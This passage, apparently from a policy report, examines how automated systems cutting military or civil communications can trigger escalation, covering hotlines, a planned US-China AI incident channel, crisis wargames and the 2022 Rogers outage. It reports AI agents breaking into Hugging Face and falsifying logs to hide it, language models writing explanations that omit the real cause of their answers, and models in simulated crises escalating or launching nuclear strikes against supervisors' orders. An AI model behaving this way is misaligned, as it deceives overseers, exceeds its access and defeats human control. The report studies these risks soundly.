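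The log also has to be protected from the system it records. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal what they had done. A jammer is unlikely to falsify its logs, but an intruder or a faulty update could damage them. The recorder should therefore be a separate device that lets the jammer add entries but not change or delete them.

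The captain can protect the log further by sending out its fingerprint, a 256-bit number that changes if anybody alters a single entry. Sending it takes 3.4 seconds at 75 bits per second, which is too long for the first report but not for the second. If the captain also sends it to the opposing commander, both sides can later confirm that nobody rewrote the log after that night. The fingerprint can't prove that the entries were accurate, because a broken sensor can log something that didn't happen.

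#### Why an automatic explanation may be wrong

Suppliers can also offer software that explains a machine's behaviour. The jammer's console might display "hostile drone control signal detected". The crew should find out how the software produces that line. It may be fixed text that appears whenever the jammer starts, or a second program may generate a likely reason from the inputs and the result. In the fishing-boat case, either could attribute the jamming to a drone that did not exist.

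Language models have a similar weakness. In an experiment published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. A command system could likewise give a fluent explanation that leaves out the real cause of its decision.

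Wood and Rebera argue that trained human judgment can make up for much of this opacity. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard sees the error on video before anyone gets hurt. Judgment works there because the guard can look at the person. The captain can likewise look at an empty sea and doubt the console's explanation, but can't determine the actual cause by judgment. The report should therefore attribute the explanation to the console, as in "CONSOLE SHOWS DRONE SIGNAL, NOT CONFIRMED". This is especially important on the outside channel, because if the captain wrongly blames the other side's drones, the opposing commander will be slower to believe the next message.

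### What hotlines have done in practice

Using an outside channel is also difficult because nobody at the other end has to answer, obey or believe the captain. Governments have used such channels for decades, but mostly in crises caused by people rather than machines.

#### From slow telegrams to the 1963 hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the crew of the submarine B-59 could not reach Moscow, the American and Soviet governments were also struggling to communicate with each other. On 26 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter that pointed towards a settlement. The letter took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

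The delay also meant that Kennedy had not yet answered the first letter when Radio Moscow broadcast a second, which added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. His advisers had to decide which to answer. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance of a settlement read out on the radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and it began working on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular imagination. It ran by cable through several European capitals, with a radio circuit as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Text gave the translators time to be exact and the leaders time to think, and it left both sides with the same record.

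The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, during the Six-Day War. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet forces in the area might have thought the United States was entering the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to inform the others concerned. Kosygin replied that he had told Egypt's president. Like the patrol ship's captain, Johnson had to explain a military action that the other side could see but might misunderstand, but unlike the captain he had a working line to someone who could pass the explanation on.

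#### The US-Russian line over Syria

Russia began air strikes in Syria in September 2015, in airspace that a US-led coalition was already using. The next month the two militaries signed an agreement on flight safety that included a telephone line between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and Russian officers in Syria.

On 17 September 2016, the coalition bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. The Russians called to report the mistake, and the telephone worked throughout. But according to the later US military investigation, the Russian caller's usual contact was not available, and the caller chose to wait for him instead of giving the message to the officer in charge. During the 27-minute wait, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. Before the attack, the Americans had also given the Russians the wrong location because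 they confused a distance from the city with a distance from its airfield.

A harder test came on 7 February 2018 near the town of Khasham. About 500 fighters allied with the Syrian government, among them Russian contractors, advanced with tanks and artillery on a post that held US soldiers and their Syrian partners. American officers spoke to their Russian counterparts before, during and after the attack. Jim Mattis, then US defence secretary, said the Russian command in Syria had assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. US aircraft and artillery struck the attackers for about three hours. The Pentagon estimated that about 100 of them died. No Americans were killed.

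The line did not prevent the battle. The Russian officers either had no control over the contractors or had some and denied it, and the public evidence doesn't show which. But the calls may have kept the fighting from spreading to the two countries' regular forces. The Americans could attack with less fear of hitting Russian troops, and Moscow could more easily choose not to respond because it had already said the attackers were not its own. The patrol ship's captain could face the same difficulty, because an opposing commander who answers the emergency number may not control whoever is flying the drones.

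#### China declines a call

After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The Pentagon promptly asked for a secure call between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

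The two countries had a defence telephone link at the time, so the obstacle was political. Washington wanted to talk because relations were bad and a misunderstanding would be dangerous. Beijing treated better relations as a condition for talking, and perhaps also refused as a protest. The refusal did not lead to a clash, but the balloon was already down, and nobody needed an answer within minutes.

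Military contact has since improved. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that a joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that the two militaries held talks on safety at sea and in the air later that month. Regular meetings don't guarantee that anyone will answer a call during a confrontation, but officers who already know one another should find it easier to recognise a genuine one.

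### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Governments have only recently begun to build hotlines for accidents caused by machines. Lawfare published an early case for them in 2024, presenting them as a layer of defence for when prevention fails. Before the September 2026 summit in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that notifications could include telling the other side when an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack.

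China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced on 26 September that China and the United States had agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House gave a similar account but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

The agreement left the details open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested some answers:

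- **What to report:** Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, expects the likeliest trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- **How a government would know:** Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.
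- **Who should answer:** Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo's second point matters because a government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company hasn't reported, and the company may take days to notice what its agents have done.

One existing model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up after a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often cite it as a precedent and that the American and Russian centres work around the clock. They mostly exchange routine notices about weapons and launches, so their staff use the link in quiet times as well as in a crisis. An AI channel might handle small incidents the same way, giving both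 sides practice before a large one.

In November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. Bessent told an audience that the two countries were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (11 November 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, published that day, Veja expected the details to follow within days. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the line is working, what it covers or who will answer it.

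Even once the channel opens, it might not help the patrol ship. Bessent described it as covering incidents with advanced AI models, and a ship's jammer probably wouldn't count as one. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a closer fit, a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents proposed by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, but neither government has endorsed it.

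### Making the emergency number worth calling

The two sides in the patrol ship's dispute have agreed on a phone number but, as far as the captain knows, on nothing else. The history of other hotlines suggests three things to settle before anyone needs to use this one.

The first is an agreed purpose. The two sides could agree in writing that either may use the line to explain gunfire, jamming or an uncrewed vehicle near the boundary, and that both will answer however bad relations are. The promise to answer addresses what went wrong in 2023. A government could still break it, but its own officers would then have to justify the breach. The stated purpose doesn't have to foresee every use, since the Syrian line began as a flight-safety measure and officers used it during a ground attack.

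The line also needs to be answered by someone with authority, or at least by a duty officer who can take a message at any hour without waiting for a particular colleague. That officer must be able to reach somebody who can tell the drones' pilots or the shore batteries to hold off. If the drones belong to a militia or another agency, the captain needs to hear that at once, as the Americans did at Khasham.

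Then the opposing commander needs a reason to believe the captain, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how the American or Chinese government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

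A rough calculation shows what would help. Suppose the opposing commander thinks it equally likely that the ship fired in self-defence and that it is starting an attack. The captain says, "We fired only at drones." An attacker would say the same, so the odds stay at one to one. Now suppose the captain also offers to sail slowly away from the boundary in full view of the shore radar, and does so. If nine in ten honest captains would do that but only three in ten attackers, the odds become:

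(1 ÷ 1) × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 3 to 1

The opposing commander should now be 75% confident that the shots were defensive. The figures are invented, but the principle applies to AI incidents. A government whose agent has broken into a foreign network could identify the machines the agent is using, so that the other side can block them, and shut the agent down while the other side watches the traffic stop. Both steps would set back a deliberate attacker. Either would be more convincing if the government gave notice before the victim discovered the intrusion.

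## Keeping a loss of communications from escalating a conflict

If the captain's report and the emergency call both fail, fleet headquarters and the opposing commander have only the patrol ship's silence to go on. Many strategists worry that such a silence could widen a conflict that neither side wants. Their argument has four premises:

1. An autonomous system cuts communications during a crisis.
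2. Leaders can't tell whether the cause is an accident or an attack.
3. They expect waiting to cost them, for example because an attacker may destroy more of their forces.
4. They therefore strike, or give their subordinates more authority to strike.

Escalation requires all four premises to hold, so most outages should end harmlessly even if each premise is plausible. For example, if each of the last three premises had an even chance of holding after an outage, only one outage in eight would lead to escalation.

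The first premise is well supported for civilian networks, where automated software caused the long outages at Facebook and AWS. For military systems in a crisis, it is still an inference from known accidents. The other premises concern how people interpret silence and respond to it.

### How much a silence reveals

Suppose headquarters thinks there is a 2% chance that an opponent will attack the ship on a given night. An attack would silence the ship 90% of the time. On a night without an attack, the ship falls silent 5% of the time for harmless reasons, such as its own jammer. Over 1,000 such nights, headquarters could expect:

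| | Nights | Nights when the ship falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20 | 18 |
| No attack | 980 | 49 |

The ship falls silent on 67 nights, and 18 of those involve an attack. A silence therefore raises the chance of an attack from 2% to about 27%:

18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27

Now suppose the jammer cuts the link so often that the ship falls silent on 30% of harmless nights. There are then 294 harmless silences instead of 49, and a silence raises the chance of an attack only to about 6%:

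18 ÷ (18 + 294) ≈ 0.06

An unreliable link is thus less likely to start a war by mistake, but it also makes real attacks harder to notice. Watch officers who have seen hundreds of harmless silences will probably stop reacting to them, and would then miss 18 of the 20 attacks. An opponent could exploit this by briefly jamming the ship's communications every few nights for a month before attacking it.

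Even a 27% chance of attack may not justify a response. Striking back makes sense only if waiting during a real attack would do more than 2.7 times (49 ÷ 18) as much harm as striking by mistake. For the unreliable link, it would have to do more than 16 times as much. The harm from waiting is only the additional damage caused by the delay. If an aircraft can reach the ship in 20 minutes, headquarters should compare the harm from a mistaken strike with the damage an attacker could do in those 20 minutes, which may be small if the ship has already sunk.

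#### When several links fail together

Leaders will be more alarmed if several units fall silent at once, but how much this raises the chance of an attack depends on whether the outages could share a harmless cause. Suppose a second patrol ship, with the same odds, stops answering on the same night. If the two ships' outages have separate causes, both will fall silent on only 0.25% of harmless nights, against 81% of nights when an opponent attacks both. The chance of an attack then rises to about 87%. But if both ships depend on one relay or receive the same faulty software update, they may always fail together. In that case the second silence adds no information, and the chance stays at 27%.

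On 24 November 1961, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, lost contact with the North American air-defence headquarters and several early-warning radar sites. The lines were supposed to be independent, so a coordinated attack seemed a likely explanation, and the command prepared its bombers for take-off. Crews already in the air then established that there was no attack. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, which had failed.

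This is good evidence for the second premise, since experienced officers suspected an attack when a single machine failed. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the officers prepared to act but also looked for other information and found it before the bombers left.

### When nuclear and conventional forces share a link

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side does something it doesn't expect the other side to see as escalatory. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, described a nuclear version in a 1982 article on NATO's northern flank. In a conventional war, NATO would have hunted Soviet attack submarines in northern waters to protect convoys crossing the Atlantic. This could also have sunk Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Moscow might have concluded that NATO was trying to destroy the Soviet nuclear deterrent, and considered using the remaining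 missiles while it still had them.

James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, applied similar reasoning to communications in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Some American satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, so an opponent in a conventional war might attack them only to help its conventional missiles get through. But the United States would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and might think the opponent was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

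He describes two other pressures. A government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons may want to use them early. If it expects to lose the sensors and links it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, it may also decide to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces while it still can.

Acton is writing about enemy attacks, but automation could create the same appearance without an attack. If, during a conventional war, cyber-defence software isolated a ground station that handles both ordinary messages and missile warning, leaders could easily mistake the loss for an enemy attack. No such case is publicly known.

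Communications could be lost at many points. In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, Ariga (2026) traces the path a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably take, from sensors through automated processing, data links and command networks to a person. An attacker could target each layer. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that attacks on nuclear command systems can confuse the organisations that run them, so leaders may get contradictory accounts of an outage from their own staff.

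### Does fear of losing control lead to a first strike?

The third and fourth premises have a long history in nuclear strategy. In 1987 Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned that the superpowers might fear for their command systems so much that they would seriously consider striking first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes his warning and reports a large wargame that tested the idea.

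The game had 580 players in 115 teams and ran twelve times at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

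The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group learned that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that they had such a weapon to use against the neighbour. The third group had both the vulnerability and the weapon, and a control group had neither.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
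|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the teams that had only a vulnerability never struck first, which contradicts Carter's fear. About 60% of the players in that group said the vulnerability made them more restrained in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second. Some thought their own weapons might not work.

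Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous. Teams that had the weapon used it as part of a plan to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams described such a plan and 39 of them relied on the cyber weapon, including some that did not have one.

#### Delegation after a vulnerability

According to the fourth premise, leaders may also delegate more authority, and the game supports this part of the argument. Many teams responded to the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or by automating it. They wanted the neighbour to know that cutting off the cabinet would not prevent retaliation.

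One team ordered its lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the nuclear command system. Such an order could turn a harmless outage into a nuclear war, because a commander whose links failed would have to judge alone whether an attack had cut them. If the odds were the same as for the patrol ship's more reliable link, a commander who assumed an attack would be wrong almost three times in four.

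#### Limits of the game

The players knew that the neighbour could cut their command system, but the system never went down. Their briefing also told them who had the cyber weapon, so they never had to decide whether an outage was an accident. The game therefore provides a lot of evidence on the third and fourth premises but none on the second. A cabinet that had just lost its links might be less patient than one that only knew it could lose them.

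Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, to see whether even an extreme threat would change decisions. The teams faced no live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second. Dividing the teams into four groups also left modest samples. If the groups were equal in size, the 21% that used nuclear weapons would be about six teams.

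### Reasons why silence might not lead to war

An outage can slow a conflict down. Leaders who have lost contact with their forces can't order them to attack. Troops also need radios to fight, and in 2022 Russian forces had to stop jamming partly because it blocked their own. But leaders can't order a ceasefire or recall an aircraft during an outage either. How each unit behaves depends on the last orders it received. A fleet whose captains may only defend themselves probably won't start a fight, but one with orders to continue an offensive will keep fighting even after both governments want to stop.

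Local commanders may also hold back, as the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 eventually did in 1962. The patrol ship's lost-contact order is meant to make this more likely by specifying that lost contact alone does not permit any new use of weapons. This protects against escalation by the silent ship, but headquarters and the opposing commander still have to restrain themselves.

#### Losing a machine instead of a crew

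A third reason for optimism is that the silent unit may have nobody aboard. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) describes seven wargames he ran in the autumn of 2017 with 28 people who had military experience. Each team planned the US response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four Americans aboard had died.

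None of the teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes on Katunian forces, and two also planned to send troops to recover the bodies.

Seven teams are too few for statistical analysis, and all the participants had American military experience. A later survey of 158 US officers gave the same general result. The officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had survived.

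This restraint has a drawback. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that leaders are readier to start confrontations when no people are at risk, so drones may make clashes more frequent but milder. Opponents may also shoot at drones more readily. With many more incidents but less danger in each, the total risk could rise or fall.

Lin-Greenberg's players also knew exactly what they had lost, who had shot it down and whether anybody had died. Headquarters staff who lose contact with a vessel know none of this. If the uncrewed boat carrying the jammer stops answering, they can at least be sure that nobody has died aboard it. But if the patrol ship stops answering, they may fear that they have lost a whole crew. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that this fear could push them towards a strike.

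#### Machines that react too quickly

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players had set their machines to different levels of autonomy partly to signal resolve. Doing this makes a threat more credible but leaves less time to correct a mistake.

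RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. This would matter for the patrol ship if the opposing side's drones were autonomous too. If the captain switched off the jammer and turned away from the boundary, a person watching on radar would probably understand, but a drone might continue its attack because nobody had programmed it to treat a ship turning away as a signal of de-escalation.

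The study was exploratory and drew these lessons from one game. It shows that machine speed can cause escalation when people play out a conflict, but not how often. RAND's key findings also don't compare games in which communications worked with games in which they failed.

### Language models in simulated crises

Defence ministries are considering AI advisers for crises, and staff who can't explain a loss of communications might well ask one. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of countries in simulated conflicts.

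The best-known early experiments, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, tested five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

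#### Accidents and deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

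The game included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended; its opponent saw just the action. The patrol ship poses a similar problem, because the opposing commander sees gunfire but not the reason for it.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. Payne's main text attributes both cases to accidents, although some footnotes describe them as choices. The model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident is more dangerous when the side that suffers it has already escalated close to all-out war.

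Deadlines had a large effect too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. That fits the third premise, since a player with a deadline loses something by waiting. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. None of the models made a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position.

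#### Models or game rules?

The cause of this aggression is disputed. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a smaller game between two nuclear-armed countries in a border conflict. The models found peaceful solutions, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the conflict on its own terms.

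League and Dawson suspect that such goals cause much of the escalation. Other researchers blame the models' training text, which contains a great deal about threats and little about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that their few runs of each version can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's because models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goals and the format of the moves separately.

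They also warn that running the same model a thousand times only measures its bias more precisely. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was repeating history. A model advising a fleet headquarters might likewise interpret a ship's silence by analogy with a famous surprise attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing beyond escalation to proliferation and arms control.

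Until researchers know where the aggression comes from, a headquarters should word its questions carefully. If it asks "How do we win this confrontation?", it gives a model the kind of goal that led to nuclear use in League and Dawson's game. It can avoid setting that goal by asking "What could explain this silence, and how could we check?"

### Which experiments cut communications

None of these studies compared players who lost communications to those who kept them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also used randomised crisis games, but it varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI.

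| Study | Players | What changed between games | Loss of communications compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 115 human teams | A known vulnerability in nuclear command; a cyber weapon | No |
| RAND | Human players in one game | Players chose their machines' level of autonomy | None reported |
| Lin-Greenberg | 7 human teams | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | No |
| CSIS | Human players | Knowledge of a rival's use of AI | No |
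| Payne | 3 language models, 21 games | The scenario, including deadlines | No, but accidents hid intent |
| League and Dawson | Language models, a few runs per version | One side's weapons and goal | No |

The experiments therefore leave the second premise untested. Its best support comes from the 1961 outage and from calculations about lost communications. A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give every team the same crisis, cut the link to a forward unit for half the teams without saying why, and record how long each team waits before it acts.

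### What a commander can do beforehand

Commanders can make misleading silences rarer and easier to interpret without waiting for that experiment.

#### Keep automated systems away from nuclear links

Planners should go through their list of channels and mark every satellite, relay and cable that also carries nuclear warnings or orders. Jammers and network-defence software should not be able to affect these links without a person's approval. A patrol ship's captain may not have clearance to know what a satellite carries, but headquarters can give the captain a list of forbidden frequencies without explaining why.

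Where possible, ordinary military traffic should use separate links. Schneider and colleagues recommend that nuclear command networks have fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that a single failure can't bring down the whole system. This also makes a cyber attack less tempting, because the attacker can't be confident it would work.

Separating nuclear from conventional communications is expensive. It could also make conventional communications safer to attack, since an opponent would no longer risk a nuclear crisis by doing so. Governments may reasonably accept this, because losing a conventional link in a war is much less serious than being mistaken about a nuclear attack.

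#### Limit how long a jammer may run

The patrol ship's jammer could stop automatically after seven minutes. Reconnecting and sending a prepared report takes two minutes, so headquarters would hear from the ship every nine minutes. A watch officer would then have one minute to reply before the captain's lost-contact order takes effect.

Headquarters would then know that an eight-minute silence is normal but a half-hour silence is not. Because the limit makes long harmless silences rare, a long silence would be stronger evidence of trouble.

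This leaves the ship without jamming for two minutes in every nine, and an opponent who noticed the pattern could time an attack for those gaps. The captain should therefore be able to extend the jamming once, which would lengthen the longest expected silence to 16 minutes. No published trial appears to have tested a rule like this, so a navy would have to test the figures at sea.

#### Announce safe behaviour

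A government can tell an opponent in advance how its machines will behave. For example, it could say that its uncrewed boats stop when they lose contact and that its ships may fall silent for several minutes while they defend themselves against drones. An opposing commander who sees a boat stop or a ship go quiet would then have a harmless explanation to consider.

Adopting safety rules for uncrewed vehicles may be worthwhile even if the other side promises nothing. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution, about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both the United States and China had large fleets of these vehicles. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules whether or not China did.

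Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who organised the game, gave several reasons. Washington would lose little, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave safely anyway, and it would pressure Beijing to do the same. Even if Chinese vehicles behaved unpredictably, American ones would not add to the confusion. Existing rules are a poor substitute, since some cover only crewed craft and others require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout.

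A government should publicly promise only what its machines can do. If it says that its jammers never run for longer than 16 minutes and one gets stuck on, the opponent will find the loss of communications more suspicious than if the government had said nothing. The announcement should also leave out exact timings, which would help an attacker more than they would reassure anyone.

#### Require a second source

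Headquarters should not treat silence as an attack until an independent source supports that conclusion. Suppose a patrol aircraft would see signs of an attack 80% of the time if there had been one, and would report them wrongly 2% of the time if there had not. The aircraft's report would change the odds considerably:

| | Chance of attack from silence alone | Aircraft reports signs of attack | Aircraft reports none |
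|---|---|---|---|
| Ship rarely falls silent by accident (5%) | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Ship often falls silent by accident (30%) | 6% | 71% | 1% |

A second source of information helps most where the link is unreliable, because staff can then take each loss of contact seriously without assuming the worst. American missile warning staff follow a similar practice called dual phenomenology, looking for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars.

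The two sources must actually be independent. An aircraft that reports through the same satellite as the ship may fall silent for the same reason. The lines through Colorado failed together in this way in 1961. A computer-generated summary that draws on the ship's last messages isn't independent either.

Sometimes no second source will be available in time, so the rule should say what headquarters may do when silence is its only evidence. Headquarters could send a search aircraft, prepare a rescue, move other ships away from the boundary and raise their readiness to defend themselves. An opponent would probably notice some of these steps, so headquarters should choose steps that don't look like preparations for an attack. For example, it should leave missile crews at normal readiness and send the search aircraft unarmed.

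## Keeping command of a civil emergency when networks fail

Fleet headquarters can order all its ships and aircraft to wait, hold fire or search for the patrol ship. In a wildfire or a flood, nobody can give orders to everyone involved. Fire, police and ambulance services have their own chiefs and legal powers, and private companies often run the power lines and phone networks. These organisations have to agree on what to do, so they need outside channels constantly, whereas the patrol ship's captain needs them only occasionally.

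The public also has to be able to call in, because emergency services learn where people need help largely from phone calls. Somebody who can't get through often can't report the fault either, so control room staff can mistake a failed phone network for a quiet night.

### The Incident Command System

Many emergency services organise a joint response through the Incident Command System (ICS). Californian fire agencies and their partners developed it after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies arrived with incompatible radios and different names for the same equipment. It is now standard across the United States, and Canada and Australia use similar systems.

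An incident commander sets the objectives. Four section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance, while three officers handle safety, public information and liaison with other agencies. Each person reports to one supervisor, who normally has three to seven subordinates. If several agencies have legal authority over the incident, their commanders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives, but each agency keeps authority over its own people. An emergency operations centre, usually some distance away, finds supplies and coordinates work beyond the scene.

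ICS already allows for some isolation. The first qualified responder to arrive takes command and hands it over only after briefing a successor. Crews also work from a plan for a set period, often 12 hours, so they know their tasks if the radio fails. But the plan doesn't cover what has changed since it was written, and each level of command needs different updates.

| Level | What people there need to hear | What can happen otherwise |
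|---|---|---|
| Crew | Their task, their escape route and hazards such as live power lines | They avoid safe streets or enter dangerous ones |
| Operations chief | Where each crew is and whether it can hold its position | A crew stays after its neighbours have withdrawn |
| Incident commander | Whether the plan is working and what other agencies have done | Police close a road that others are using for an evacuation |
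| Emergency operations centre | What the commander needs and which area to warn next | Warnings go out late or to the wrong place |
| Public | Where to go and how to call for help | People drive towards the danger or keep dialling a number that doesn't work |

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, carried its mobile and home services over one core network. On 8 July 2022 its engineers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information the outer routers sent to the core routers. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator.

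| Eastern time, 8–9 July | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:43 am | 0 | Engineers delete the filter |
| 4:58 am | 15 min | The core routers can no longer handle traffic |
| 6:00 am | 1 h 17 min | Rogers' chief technology officer tells two rival companies about the outage and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
| 8:39 am | 3 h 56 min | Rogers notifies the companies that deliver 911 calls |
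| 8:54 am | 4 h 11 min | Rogers first tells the public |
| 11:19 am | 6 h 36 min | Rogers notifies the regulator and warns the operator of the national alert system that alerts won't reach its customers |
| About 7 pm | About 14 h | Engineers identify the cause |
| 7:00 am | 26 h 17 min | The outage ends |

Rogers had trouble assembling its crisis team because most of the staff used Rogers phones and internet connections. Remote employees couldn't reach the network for managing equipment because it ran over the failed core. Like Facebook's engineers in 2021, they had to travel to the machines. After almost five hours, Rogers started sending SIM cards from other carriers to its sites so that staff could phone one another.

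Many customers couldn't call 911 either. A phone can use a rival's network for an emergency call if its own is unavailable, but Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so most phones didn't switch. Removing the SIM card could have helped, but Rogers did not tell its customers this.

Pelmorex, the company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts, learned of the outage from media reports and its own staff's disrupted service. It contacted Rogers at 9:25 am and, about 15 minutes later, sent an alert for Langham, Saskatchewan. Rogers' alert centre received the message but couldn't deliver it to phones, so a receipt from the centre would not have shown whether anyone had seen the warning.

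Engineers had to choose a repair without the error logs from the crashed routers. They had also made several changes that night, and for hours they focused on the core routers, although the fault was in the outer ones. The chief technology officer's warning about cyberattacks probably did no harm, since he only asked two companies to be careful. But he was an experienced executive, and he still considered an attack when his own company's mistake was to blame.

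Software also contributed to the decision to make the change. Rogers had initially rated its seven-phase upgrade as "High" risk. Its risk algorithm gave credit for earlier successes and lowered the sixth phase to "Low", so the staff did not need laboratory tests or senior approval. Even if the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence. For somebody who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a standard formula (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance that the sixth phase fails at:

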